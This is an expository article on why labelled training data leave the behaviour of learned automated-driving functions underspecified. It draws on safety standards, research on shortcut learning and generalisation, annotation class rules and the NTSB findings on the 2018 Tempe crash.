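# Specifying the intended behaviour of learned driving functions beyond their labelled training data

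## Learned driving functions and the purpose of a specification

An automated vehicle's software turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. Programmers write some of that software as explicit rules. For the rest, they train a model, usually a neural network, on examples. A learned driving function is any part of a driving system whose behaviour comes from such training. It can be a detector that finds pedestrians, a predictor that estimates where a cyclist will go, a planner that picks a path, or a single network that turns camera images into a trajectory.

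Labelled examples define correct behaviour only in the situations they contain. A specification states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, including inputs that nobody has recorded, and engineers can check the finished vehicle against it. For conventional software, they write the specification before the program. With a learned function, they often have the examples first and may never write a full specification. Without one, they need another way to define acceptable behaviour in situations the examples don't cover.

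### Where learning enters a driving system

The traditional design is a chain of modules, which the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates how other road users will move, planning chooses the car's path, and control converts that path into steering and pedal commands. Each module has its own technical objective, and engineers can inspect what passes from one to the next.

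The typical learned function in perception is a detector trained on labelled boxes. An annotator draws a rectangle around a pedestrian in a camera image and labels it "pedestrian". Training then adjusts the network until its boxes and class names are close to the annotator's. These labels record what is in the scene, but not how the car should respond to it.

A planner receives the detected objects, the map and the route, and outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. The label is usually the recorded path that a human driver took from that point, and training a planner to fit such recordings is called imitation learning. Labels for predictors similarly come from what other road users did next. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) still described planning as mostly conventional software, with neural networks used mainly for sensing.

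That division has since blurred. Developers moved to unified networks, according to *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026), because separately trained modules lose information at each handover and pass their errors down the chain. Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end when its developers optimise the whole mapping, from driving inputs to a driving action or trajectory, for that final output. Many such networks still build a bird's-eye view or a list of objects as an intermediate step, and their developers may also train those stages on bounding boxes. For the final output, however, nearly all of this work relies on imitating logged expert driving, because a simulator good enough to learn in is still expensive.

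A dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo shows what such a label looks like. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, collected 4,021 driving segments of rare and difficult situations. The input is the view from eight cameras, the car's path over the past four seconds with its speed and acceleration, and a command to go straight, left or right. The label is the car's logged path over the following five seconds, at four positions per second, so twenty points in all. (Some of the logs come from cars that were driving themselves, so the "expert" is not always a person.)

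A logged path is seldom the only acceptable one. To avoid an obstacle, one driver may swerve partly off the road and another may brake hard, and both may have acted well, but a score based on distance from the log will be lower for one of them. For the validation part of the dataset, Xu and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate three possible trajectories at selected moments on a scale from 0 to 10, and made sure that at least one of the three scored above 6. These ratings come closer to describing what is acceptable, but each set still applies to only one moment on one road.

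### Intended, specified and implemented behaviour

*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019), from the car supplier Bosch, distinguishes between what developers, customers or society intended, what someone specified, and how the system actually behaves. Any two of these can disagree. A car can pass every check against its written requirements and still fail at its job because the requirements missed part of what people intended.

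Engineers distinguish verification, which compares a product with its specification, from validation, which checks whether the product serves its purpose. Poddey and colleagues imagine an omniscient observer who could sort every combination of purpose, surroundings and technical design into valid and invalid. If the observer wrote down the boundary between the two, validation would reduce to verification, because engineers would only have to check which side their system fell on. No one has such a boundary, and it would be too intricate to handle if they did.

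The word "intended" has two senses here that are easy to confuse. In ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving automation, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality". Rueß and Burton use "intended" in its everyday sense, for what the people responsible for the vehicle want, whether or not it is written down. Intended and specified behaviour can differ only in the everyday sense, and this difference is the semantic gap. Rueß and Burton trace it to three causes, which Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) had earlier set out at more length in *Mind the Gaps*.

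One is the environment. A city street holds road users of many shapes, speeds and abilities, and it changes as new kinds of vehicle appear and people alter their habits around automated cars. Engineers call such surroundings an open context, meaning that no one can describe them completely at design time. Their main response is to restrict the operational design domain, which ISO defines as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". These conditions can concern place, time, weather or the system itself, such as its speed or the range of its sensors. A domain might consist of straight inner-city roads with one lane each way, parking lanes on both sides, pedestrians and stationary vehicles. Burton and colleagues point out that narrowing the domain also limits what the car can do, so that some motorway systems, for instance, are not allowed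 to overtake. A list of what can occur in the domain does not settle what the car should do when it occurs, so engineers also need a behaviour specification.

The complexity of the system itself is another cause, because engineers who do not fully understand their system cannot know which features of the world the specification should cover. Burton and colleagues give the example of a network that puts the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame and at 26% in the next, where it favours a road sign, although a person would see no difference between the frames. Such an error may be more than the implementation fault it appears to be, because the choice of technology also changes what the specification has to mention. Poddey and colleagues note that metal structures may matter to a car with radar, and that heat radiation may be irrelevant until someone fits a sensor that responds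 to it.

The last cause is the transfer of decisions that used to rest on human judgement. An assistance system could leave difficult cases to the driver. Without a driver in reserve, the specification has to cover them all, including those in which no completely safe option is left. Even a simple rule requires considerable judgement. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing as someone is about to step out. The car should stop, but the right behaviour is less clear if the person wants to cross a little way beside the markings. An adult will probably wait for the car to pass, but a child may believe they have right of way there too. Passengers may want the car to stop only when a collision is imminent, whereas pedestrians expect it to slow down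 early. A human driver resolves these questions on the spot, but developers have to resolve them in advance by making assumptions, any of which can make the specification wrong.

Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning shifts the difficulty from specifying behaviour to showing that the learned behaviour meets the intent. Developers no longer have to write the specification, so they have less written down to compare the behaviour with.

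Learning is not to blame for the gap, though. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, has said that machine learning breaks the "Vee", the standard engineering sequence from requirements down to code and back up through tests. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) reply in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of the damage comes from the open context and would also affect a hand-written system. They seem to be right about the environment and the transferred decisions. A programmer who hasn't decided how the vehicle should respond to the child beside the crossing cannot code that response. With learning, however, developers can build and ship the function without noticing that the decision is missing.

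### What engineers use a specification for

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, is the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. It deals with harm from malfunctions. Engineers first identify hazards, such as following another vehicle too closely. For each hazard, they judge how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These judgements determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). The engineers then set a safety goal to counter the hazard and refine it into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements. Each requirement normally inherits the level of its safety goal, which determines how rigorous the development must be.

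Specifications connect the steps in this chain. At each step down, engineers verify that the more detailed specification is faithful to the one above. On the way back up, they derive tests from the same specifications. Finally, they assemble a safety case, a documented argument linking the finished software to the hazards it was meant to prevent.

The chain assumes that the requirements at each level are complete. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue that a component breaks this assumption when a training set replaces its specification, an observation they credit to earlier work on driver assistance. A training set is finite and may not be representative of the potentially infinite set of inputs that a specification covers. Training cannot replace verification either, because it only fits the model to the training set, as far as the model and the algorithm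 allow. Rueß and Burton are more willing to call data a specification, and write that developers specify learned components "by means of data", but they too want further requirements, such as stability under small changes to the input.

Some of the loss can be repaired. "Identify pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement that engineers can trace to a hazard, but defining a pedestrian is harder. Salay and colleagues doubt that rules alone can do it, because people understand such categories partly through examples. They conclude that ISO 26262 should relax its demand for completeness and ask for partial specifications where it can. They also advise that the standard should not encourage end-to-end networks, which have no separate components to which engineers could attach requirements, and whose internal structure can change arbitrarily when developers retrain them. Research has since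 moved toward end-to-end networks.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, put a number on what goes missing. The software part of ISO 26262 contains 83 methods, each with a degree of recommendation for each risk grade. They took the verification methods and the testing methods in turn and asked which of them an engineer could still apply under a given condition. For risk grade *a* the score is

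S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a),

where both sums run over all methods *m* of the type in question. C(m) is 1 if the method remains applicable and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Suppose a group has four methods, one highly recommended and three recommended, so that the weights add up to 5. If the condition rules out the highly recommended one, the score is 3/5, or 0.60. The published figures are averages over the four grades, which hardly differ from one another.

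| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the weighted methods for both verification and testing can't be used. An opaque implementation harms verification more, because much of it depends on people reading the design or the code, but it barely affects testing, which needs only inputs and expected outputs.

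A neural network that detects pedestrians usually suffers from both conditions at once, a case the table leaves out. If taking away a resource never makes a method usable, the network's scores can be no higher than the lower figure in each column, which is 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The scores depend on the two researchers' judgement of which methods apply. Each method is weighted by how strongly the standard recommends it, which may differ from how many faults it finds, so the scores are not proportional to safety. They are also based on the 2011 edition of the standard. In 2022, however, Rueß and Burton still found that certification regimes required correct and complete specifications before operation. A further revision is under way, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* was a working draft in March 2026.

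### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 assumes that the specified function is safe and guards against departures from it. ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality", addresses the harm a car can do while every part works as designed, and divides the causes into two groups. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the short range of a sensor. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples of the latter are a cruise control whose incomplete rule for following distance brings the car too close to the one in front, and an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because it is missing from the specification.

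Either kind can lie dormant until a triggering condition activates it. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, even though nothing has broken. The weak classification is the insufficiency, and the circumstance that led to the mistake is the triggering condition.

ISO recognises that developers will know of some insufficiencies and not of others, and the standard has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios. As Rueß and Burton describe the approach, engineers divide the possible situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. They try to shrink the known unsafe group and to discover as many unknown unsafe situations as a given effort allows. They then have to estimate the residual risk from those they fail to discover. The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring vehicles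 after release and extended the scope to all levels of driving automation.

ISO 21448 has two limits that matter for learned functions. First, Salem and colleagues observe that it requires developers to look for gaps in a behaviour specification but does not explain how to write one. Second, it focuses on gaps that lead to hazards. ISO notes that the specified behaviour may carry no unreasonable risk and still differ from what the driver expects. A car that hesitates for no reason at every junction could be an example, so the semantic gap is wider than the insufficiencies the standard addresses.

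Nolte and colleagues use a hypothetical case that illustrates the method well. An automated car drives along a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The hazard is injury to a vulnerable road user, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with such people. The car follows its lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. The engineers trace this to the specification, which never mentions occluded areas, places the sensors cannot see into and where a pedestrian may be standing. The triggering condition is the presence of someone in such a place. Up to this point the analysis would be the same for hand-written software. The remedy is to add occlusions to the car's model of the world and to require that the car respond to road users who may be hidden there. If the perception and planning are learned, the training set must also contain labelled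 occluded areas, so that the network encounters them in training. The behaviour specification must still define how slowly the car should pass them.

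## Why labelled examples leave behaviour in new situations undetermined

Suppose that a car's software reduces every scene to ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a pedestrian is in view, whether the light is red and whether the road is wet. Ten features give 2^10, or 1,024, possible scenes. Annotators correctly label 900 of them "brake" or "don't brake". Either label is still possible for each of the other 124 scenes, so 2^124 different rules (about 2 × 10^37) fit all 900 labels. For any one unlabelled scene, exactly half of those rules give "brake". Engineers therefore can't infer the correct action in an unlabelled scene from the labels unless they assume something about how scenes resemble one another.

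The gap is far wider with cameras. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a small network on 236,882 five-frame clips from 3.3 hours of driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator. The colour images measure only 96 by 96 pixels, but the number of possible images of that size has more than 66,000 digits. Nearly all of these are noise that no camera will record, but a real street can still produce far more scenes than anyone could label.

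### How training fills in the rest

A trained network produces an output for every scene, labelled or not. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the outputs fit the labels. Many functions fit the labels, and which one training produces depends on the network's architecture, the starting weights, the order of the examples and the size of each adjustment. Engineers choose these settings largely to make training fast and stable. The settings make some functions more likely than others, which is why networks do much better than chance on new images, but they don't specify what the car should do.

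*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. One of its examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. With illustrative values, β = 0.5 and D = 4 give the same early curve as β = 0.35 and D = 10, because the difference is 0.25 in both cases. Yet the first outbreak peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 36%. The forecast depends on the value of D from which the fitting started.

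The same group then looked for this effect in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection and changed only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test photos, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

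D'Amour and colleagues also used ObjectNet, a collection of images that show familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. On average, two copies gave different answers for 51% of its images, compared with about 25% for ImageNet photos of the same kinds of object. The models averaged only 26% accuracy on ObjectNet, and models that are wrong this often are bound to disagree on some images, so the pixelation result is clearer evidence. ResNet-50 is now an old and small model, but its copies had the same labels, architecture and training goal and still differed in a way that the ordinary test could not detect.

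### What a good test score guarantees

Developers normally judge a model on examples they held back from training, which is statistically sound. If they draw 10,000 test scenes at random and count each output as right or wrong, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, puts the true error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence. The bound holds for any network, whether or not anyone understands how it works.

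But it applies only to the same measure of error and the same mix of scenes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, point out that a model could reach the lowest possible expected loss and still violate an important requirement. This happens if the loss function barely penalises the violation, or if the situations in which it matters hardly occur in the data. In the toy case, suppose the 124 unlabelled scenes make up one in every thousand that the car meets. A network that gets all of them wrong and every other scene right scores 99.9%.

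For a planner, the mix of scenes changes as soon as the network takes the wheel. The recordings contain only positions that the expert reached, whereas the network's small errors carry the car into positions that the expert never visited. Kieto gives the standard bound for this:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + O(T²ε),

where J is the expected cost of a drive, ε is the learner's error rate in situations taken from the expert's drives, and T is the number of decisions. The extra cost can grow with the square of T because one mistake may spoil every decision after it, so a drive of twice the length can have four times the extra cost. At twenty decisions per second, a one-minute drive already has a T of 1,200. A held-out score measures only ε.

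Where the guarantee does not apply, labelled examples can fail in four ways. The relevant case may be missing. Two features may always occur together in the data, so the labels fit either one. A hazard may be correctly labelled but so rare that it hardly affects the average. Or the examples may show behaviour that nobody wants. These failures need different remedies, and collecting more of the same data helps with only some of them.

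### Missing cases

Recordings from a single city omit driving conditions found only elsewhere. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained driving policies to imitate human drivers in one city and tested them in a simulation of another. A policy trained on 3,200 Boston scenarios reached its goal in 42% of the Singapore tests, compared with 55% for a policy trained on the same number of Singapore scenarios. In one case from the reverse test, the Singapore policy keeps to the left in Boston, and two of the cars it controls collide head-on within four seconds. The Singapore labels were correct, but they fit "keep left" and "keep to the side that local law requires" equally well.

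Wang and colleagues then had copies of the Boston policy drive among themselves on the Singapore map, with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for colliding or leaving the road. Success rose to between 87% and 94% without any Singapore recordings. The same training on Boston roads helped much less in Singapore. The improvement came from the layout of the new city and an explicit statement of what counts as failure, neither of which the Boston labels contained. The researchers acknowledge that local customs that don't show up on a map remain a weakness of the method.

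Learning from rewards does not remove the problem by itself. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares three drivers trained with rewards in one CARLA town. In four towns that were new to them, they completed on average 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8% of their tasks. The lower collision speed of the paper's proposed driver did carry over, averaging about 5 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for the other two.

A new town changes many things at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, therefore built 100 pairs of CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair share the same place and traffic, but one contains a familiar situation and the other an altered version, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian would normally be. The success rates of seven learned models were on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the altered routes. The altered routes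 were still solvable, since a rule-based driver's success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%. The researchers had extended that driver to handle the new situations, and it could read the simulator's internal state.

The models did worst when the car had to do something that the training data rarely showed. In one set of routes, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car should stop and wait. PlanT 2.0, a planner, lost about 70% of its combined score there (a measure of how often and how well a model completes its routes), even though it receives the exact position of every object from the simulator. In another set, a small group of pedestrians walks along the car's lane. SimLingo, a model that drives from camera images and can describe its actions in words, collided in 87% of these cases, and its descriptions often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

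Other behaviour transferred well. The four strongest models lost only about 7% of their score when they had to slow down for something unfamiliar, and they mostly ignored objects that were irrelevant to their path. But two of the models reacted correctly more often to deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles. An engineer writing a rule for animals on the road would be unlikely to make that distinction.

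### Features that coincide in the data

A cow detector may learn from photographs in which every cow stands on grass. Grass then predicts the label as well as the cow does, so the detector can rely on the grass, however many such photographs it learns from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that it may then miss a cow on sand.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example from driving. A network learns to brake from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can fit the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, but when the network is driving, the light stays off until something else applies the brake. The network drives better with the dashboard hidden, even though it has less information.

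The brake light is an illustration, but the researchers tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but some also received the expert's previous action as input, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations increased, while those that did needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the networks that saw the previous action had lower error on held-out demonstrations but still played worse.

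de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier team's results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One driving network received the car's recent path as an extra input and another did not. The extra input improved the score on held-out recordings (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but average collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A developer who chose between the two by held-out score would nevertheless have picked the one that crashed more.

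The altered routes in *Fail2Drive* exposed similar shortcuts in recent models. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones at roadworks but left the large warning sign that blocked the lane, PlanT 2.0's score dropped from 100 to 0. For TransFuser++, which has a camera and a laser scanner, removing only the sign lowered the score from 33 to 0. In the standard CARLA scenarios, cones, signs and blocked lanes appear together, so a model can learn to change lanes at the cones without learning to avoid obstacles.

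D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two situations that can look alike from outside. In the first, the data contain enough information to learn either the intended solution or a shortcut, and training happens to produce the shortcut. In the second, the shortcut is the best possible answer to the training problem. Their example of the second is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, some of which may not have been recoverable from the skin itself, so an ideal learner would have used them too. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, describes another case of the second kind, in which part of a network can match its target exactly by copying one of its inputs. The paper says that no amount of data removes this shortcut, and that researchers have so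 far needed either a separate fix for each instance or the general but burdensome remedy of asking an expert during the drive.

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses information missing from the recordings. With n features, any subset could be the true cause of the expert's actions, which gives 2^n candidates. They trained one network that can act on any subset, then looked for situations in which different subsets led to different actions and asked the expert what to do there. Where no expert was available, they had the network act on different subsets and compared the results.

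### Rare hazards in an average

A model that predicts ordinary driving better can also do worse in rare hazards, even when the data contain those hazards with correct labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe two models that learn to predict human driving. On a wide road, a human may drive slightly to the left or right, so a model can at best match that spread. Model A matches it better than model B. But when a rare hazard appears, model A gives equal probability to hitting it and going round it, while model B almost always goes round it.

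No further figures are given, so the following ones are illustrative. The loss at each moment is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human's action. Hazards appear in one moment in 10,000, and the human always goes round them. Model B gives this action a probability of 99.9%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary road (99.99% of moments) | 1.000 | 1.010 |
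| Loss in hazards (0.01% of moments) | 0.693 | 0.001 |
| Average loss | 0.99997 | 1.00990 |
| Hazards hit per million moments | 50 | 0.1 |

Model A has the lower average loss, but if each car acts according to its model's probabilities, model A's car hits 500 times as many hazards. Model A's higher loss in hazards adds only 0.00007 to its average, so a 1% advantage on ordinary roads outweighs it. Hazards would have to make up about one moment in 70 for the averages to be equal. More recordings with the same mix of situations would only make the estimate of model A's lead more precise.

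A large experiment suggests that the same is true of real data. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco by Waymo vehicles, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model ranked the segments by how likely a planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. A policy trained only by imitation, on 6.4 million ordinary segments, collided or left the road in 4.35% of all test segments and in 9.74% of the hardest 1%.

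Training the same kind of policy on 400,000 segments from the hardest tenth lowered its failure rate on the hardest 1% to 5.79%, with far less data. Adding an explicit penalty for coming too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road helped further. The method that combined imitation with this penalty failed in 2.59% of the hardest segments, 38% less often than the best method that used imitation alone (4.21%).

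The combined policy was safer but made less progress, covering only 88% of the human drivers' distance, compared with 97% for that imitation method. The other road users in the simulation also replayed their recorded movements and could not react. When Lu and colleagues examined 40 of the combined policy's failures, 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user ran into a car that had departed from the recording. The comparison still supports the arithmetic above, because the policy became safer once the hazards had more weight and someone had stated what to avoid.

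### Examples that are themselves wrong

Many drivers roll slowly through stop signs where the law requires a full stop. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use this as their example of human behaviour that a self-driving car should not copy. An imitation loss counts the recorded rolling stop as correct and penalises a full stop for differing from it.

Simulated experts have similar faults. Kieto's 3.3 hours of demonstrations came from an autopilot that ignored traffic lights and signs, so they contain no example of a car stopping for a red light. Kieto states this and does not claim that the network obeys traffic rules.

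If anything, more data makes this failure worse, because the model learns the habit more exactly. Developers can remove the bad examples or correct their labels, but they first need to say which examples are bad. A filter for rolling stops has to include the rule that a car must come to a standstill at the sign. Developers can't get that rule from the recordings, which show what drivers did but not whether it was right.

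### Whether more data would settle the matter

The best objection to this argument is that the opening count treats all 2^124 ways of completing the labels as equally likely, which no useful learning method does. People also learn from limited examples, yet a driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still avoids it. If a network learns from enough varied material, it may come to favour functions similar to those a person would, and the freedom left by the labels may then matter little in practice.

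D'Amour and colleagues repeated their test with a larger classifier pretrained on JFT-300M, a much bigger image collection. Its accuracy on ObjectNet was 52%, twice that of ResNet-50, and two copies disagreed on 25% of the images instead of 51%. The copies still disagreed almost three times as often on ObjectNet as on ImageNet photos of the same kinds of object. Wang and colleagues cite work by the British company Wayve in which large models drove in new cities without extra demonstrations if the cities were similar enough to the training data. They also note that automated vehicles now outperform human drivers in certain environments but operate reliably on only a small fraction of the world's roads.

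After training on 3.3 hours of examples, Kieto's network drove in a CARLA town that was not in those examples. This is limited evidence of how it would behave in new situations, because Kieto observed the driving but did not measure it, there was no other traffic, and the simulator's map gave the network the centre line of its lane.

More training does less to prepare a planner for new situations when the training lacks variety. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a planner by letting copies of it drive among themselves for a total of 10^11 steps across all the cars. Among its own copies, the planner caused almost no collisions. When a simple rule-based model controlled the other cars, the planner caused about ten times as many, and this rate did not fall steadily as training went on. The gap between the two conditions was larger with a more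 detailed reward. The researchers credit another system, GigaFlow, with overcoming the problem. Its training covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and also varied the rewards, so that the cars met many styles of driving.

Broad pre-training did not guarantee good performance in the *Fail2Drive* tests either. SimLingo builds on a model that had already learned from images and text, yet its combined score fell by 23% on the altered routes, a larger drop than for TransFuser++ or HiP-AD, two strong models that also drive from sensor data. These are research models tested in a simulator, though, and much larger ones may do better. More varied data will probably keep reducing the failures caused by missing cases, and some of those caused by coinciding features.

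Suppose the reply is right and some future network responds to every new situation as a person would. It would then roll through stop signs in towns it had never visited. It would also have to respond as some particular person, and people differ. One careful driver slows to walking pace for the child beside the pedestrian crossing, while another only lifts off the accelerator. The same recordings are compatible with both. Even with a good prediction of what drivers do in that situation, the people responsible for the car would still have to decide which response they want from it.

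They would also have no way to confirm that the network was right. Gerstenecker and colleagues could score their models because they had decided in advance what each scene required, such as waiting at a blocked road or keeping a safe distance behind pedestrians. These decisions amounted to a small specification for 17 kinds of situation. Without a specification, no one can say whether a car that stops or a car that swerves has failed.

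A favourable verdict can also go out of date. Salay and Czarnecki warn that the conditions a vehicle meets can drift away from its training set over time. Developers also retrain their networks, and the 50 copies of ResNet-50 showed how much a network's behaviour can change when only the random seed differs. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers should test explicitly for every required behaviour that an ordinary held-out score does not guarantee. Developers can do this only if someone has written the requirements down.

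## What class definitions, labelling rules and data requirements specify

Part of a specification exists before training starts. Before annotators can label an image, someone has to decide where and when to record, which classes there are, what belongs in each and how to draw the boxes. These decisions affect what the car will do, although the people who make them may see them as data preparation.

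### Choosing the classes

A class list determines which distinctions a detector can pass on to the rest of the car. *nuScenes* (2020) describes a public driving dataset with 23 general classes and reduces them to ten for a detection competition. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all become "pedestrian". Nine classes, including animals, debris, ambulances, strollers and wheelchairs, become "void" and are excluded.

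A planner that receives only the ten remaining classes can't give a child more room than an adult, or make way for an ambulance, unless it gets that information from elsewhere. Without that information, the car will treat children like adults even if nobody specified this behaviour. Rarity may explain some of the omissions. The *data card nuScenes* lists 503 labels for wheelchairs, 0.04% of the total, compared with 97,959 for traffic cones. A competition can reasonably leave out so small a class, but a car on public roads will still encounter people in wheelchairs.

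A single set of recordings can have two class lists. Waymo's open dataset has boxes for four classes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. A subset of the camera images also has pixel labels in 28 classes, which separate trailers from cars and motorcyclists from cyclists. Two developers could therefore train on the same recordings and end up with detectors that divide road users differently.

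### Rules for annotators

Annotators also need rules for applying the classes. *Annotation Instructions*, a help page from the Swedish annotation company Kognic, defines an instruction as "a specification of what you want to be annotated", with guidance on how to do it. It gives the example of a rule that the box around a car should leave out the side mirrors. A detector trained under this rule produces boxes slightly narrower than the cars. The planner's designers need to know the rule too, because if the planner keeps half a metre from the box, the automated vehicle will pass less than half a metre from the mirror.

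A person pushing a bicycle is harder to classify. *Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, defines pedestrians as "individuals traveling on foot", so this person is a pedestrian beside a bicycle. But two separate boxes don't show that the person and the bicycle will move together. A labelling format from ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, can record this relation, and its documentation uses a pedestrian and a bicycle as the example. If an annotator instead draws one box and labels it "cyclist", a prediction model may forecast that the person will ride along the lane.

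*Mixed Signals* defines a trailer as a towed vehicle without a motor. The definition doesn't mention the load, so annotators could label a car on a trailer as a car, include it in the trailer's box or leave it out. If they label it as a car, the planner will receive a scene in which one car follows another at almost no distance. If they leave it out, the training set will contain clear pictures of cars with no car label. The intended behaviour helps to settle the rule, because the driving function should treat the towing vehicle, trailer and load as one long object that moves together, and the labels should make that possible.

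Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, studied how companies handle such questions. ("RE" stands for requirements engineering.) They held 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations, and identified five challenges: gaps in the coverage of unusual cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency and limited resources. The first came up in 16 interviews. One open question was whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, as was already the case in the *nuScenes* dataset. Another difficulty was an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object, which annotators can interpret in different ways.

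An instruction to box only the visible part of a pedestrian can change the car's estimate of where that person is. Suppose the software estimates distance from the height of the box, and a parked car hides the pedestrian's lower half. A box around the visible half is half as tall, so the software estimates that the pedestrian is twice as far away.

When the labelling rules do not settle a case, the annotator decides how to label it, often under time pressure. Interviewees told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators skipped unusual cases to meet quotas, and that one team had cut its manual checks from 10% to 5%. One interviewee could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which fault. The remedies they recommended included expert rulings on unclear cases and a record linking each batch of labels to the rules in force at the time.

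### Classes and assumed goals in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The nearest marked crossing was 380 feet (116 metres) away. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and it used the class to predict where the object would go.

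It generally expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to follow that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and assumed that they would stay where they were. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no goal either, although the system could predict that they would cross from their measured movement, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the system ignored its earlier positions. The NTSB's timeline shows how these rules worked together:

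| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Along that lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
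| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian and did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than the design allowed. The system delayed its response for one second so that the human operator could take over, but the operator had been looking down towards a phone. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

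A correct class might have been enough, because steady tracking as a pedestrian could have produced a crossing path, but it would not have supplied the missing assumption. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software had no goal for people crossing away from junctions, although Uber trained its operators for such encounters. Lack of experience can't explain the omission, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally met people crossing this way.

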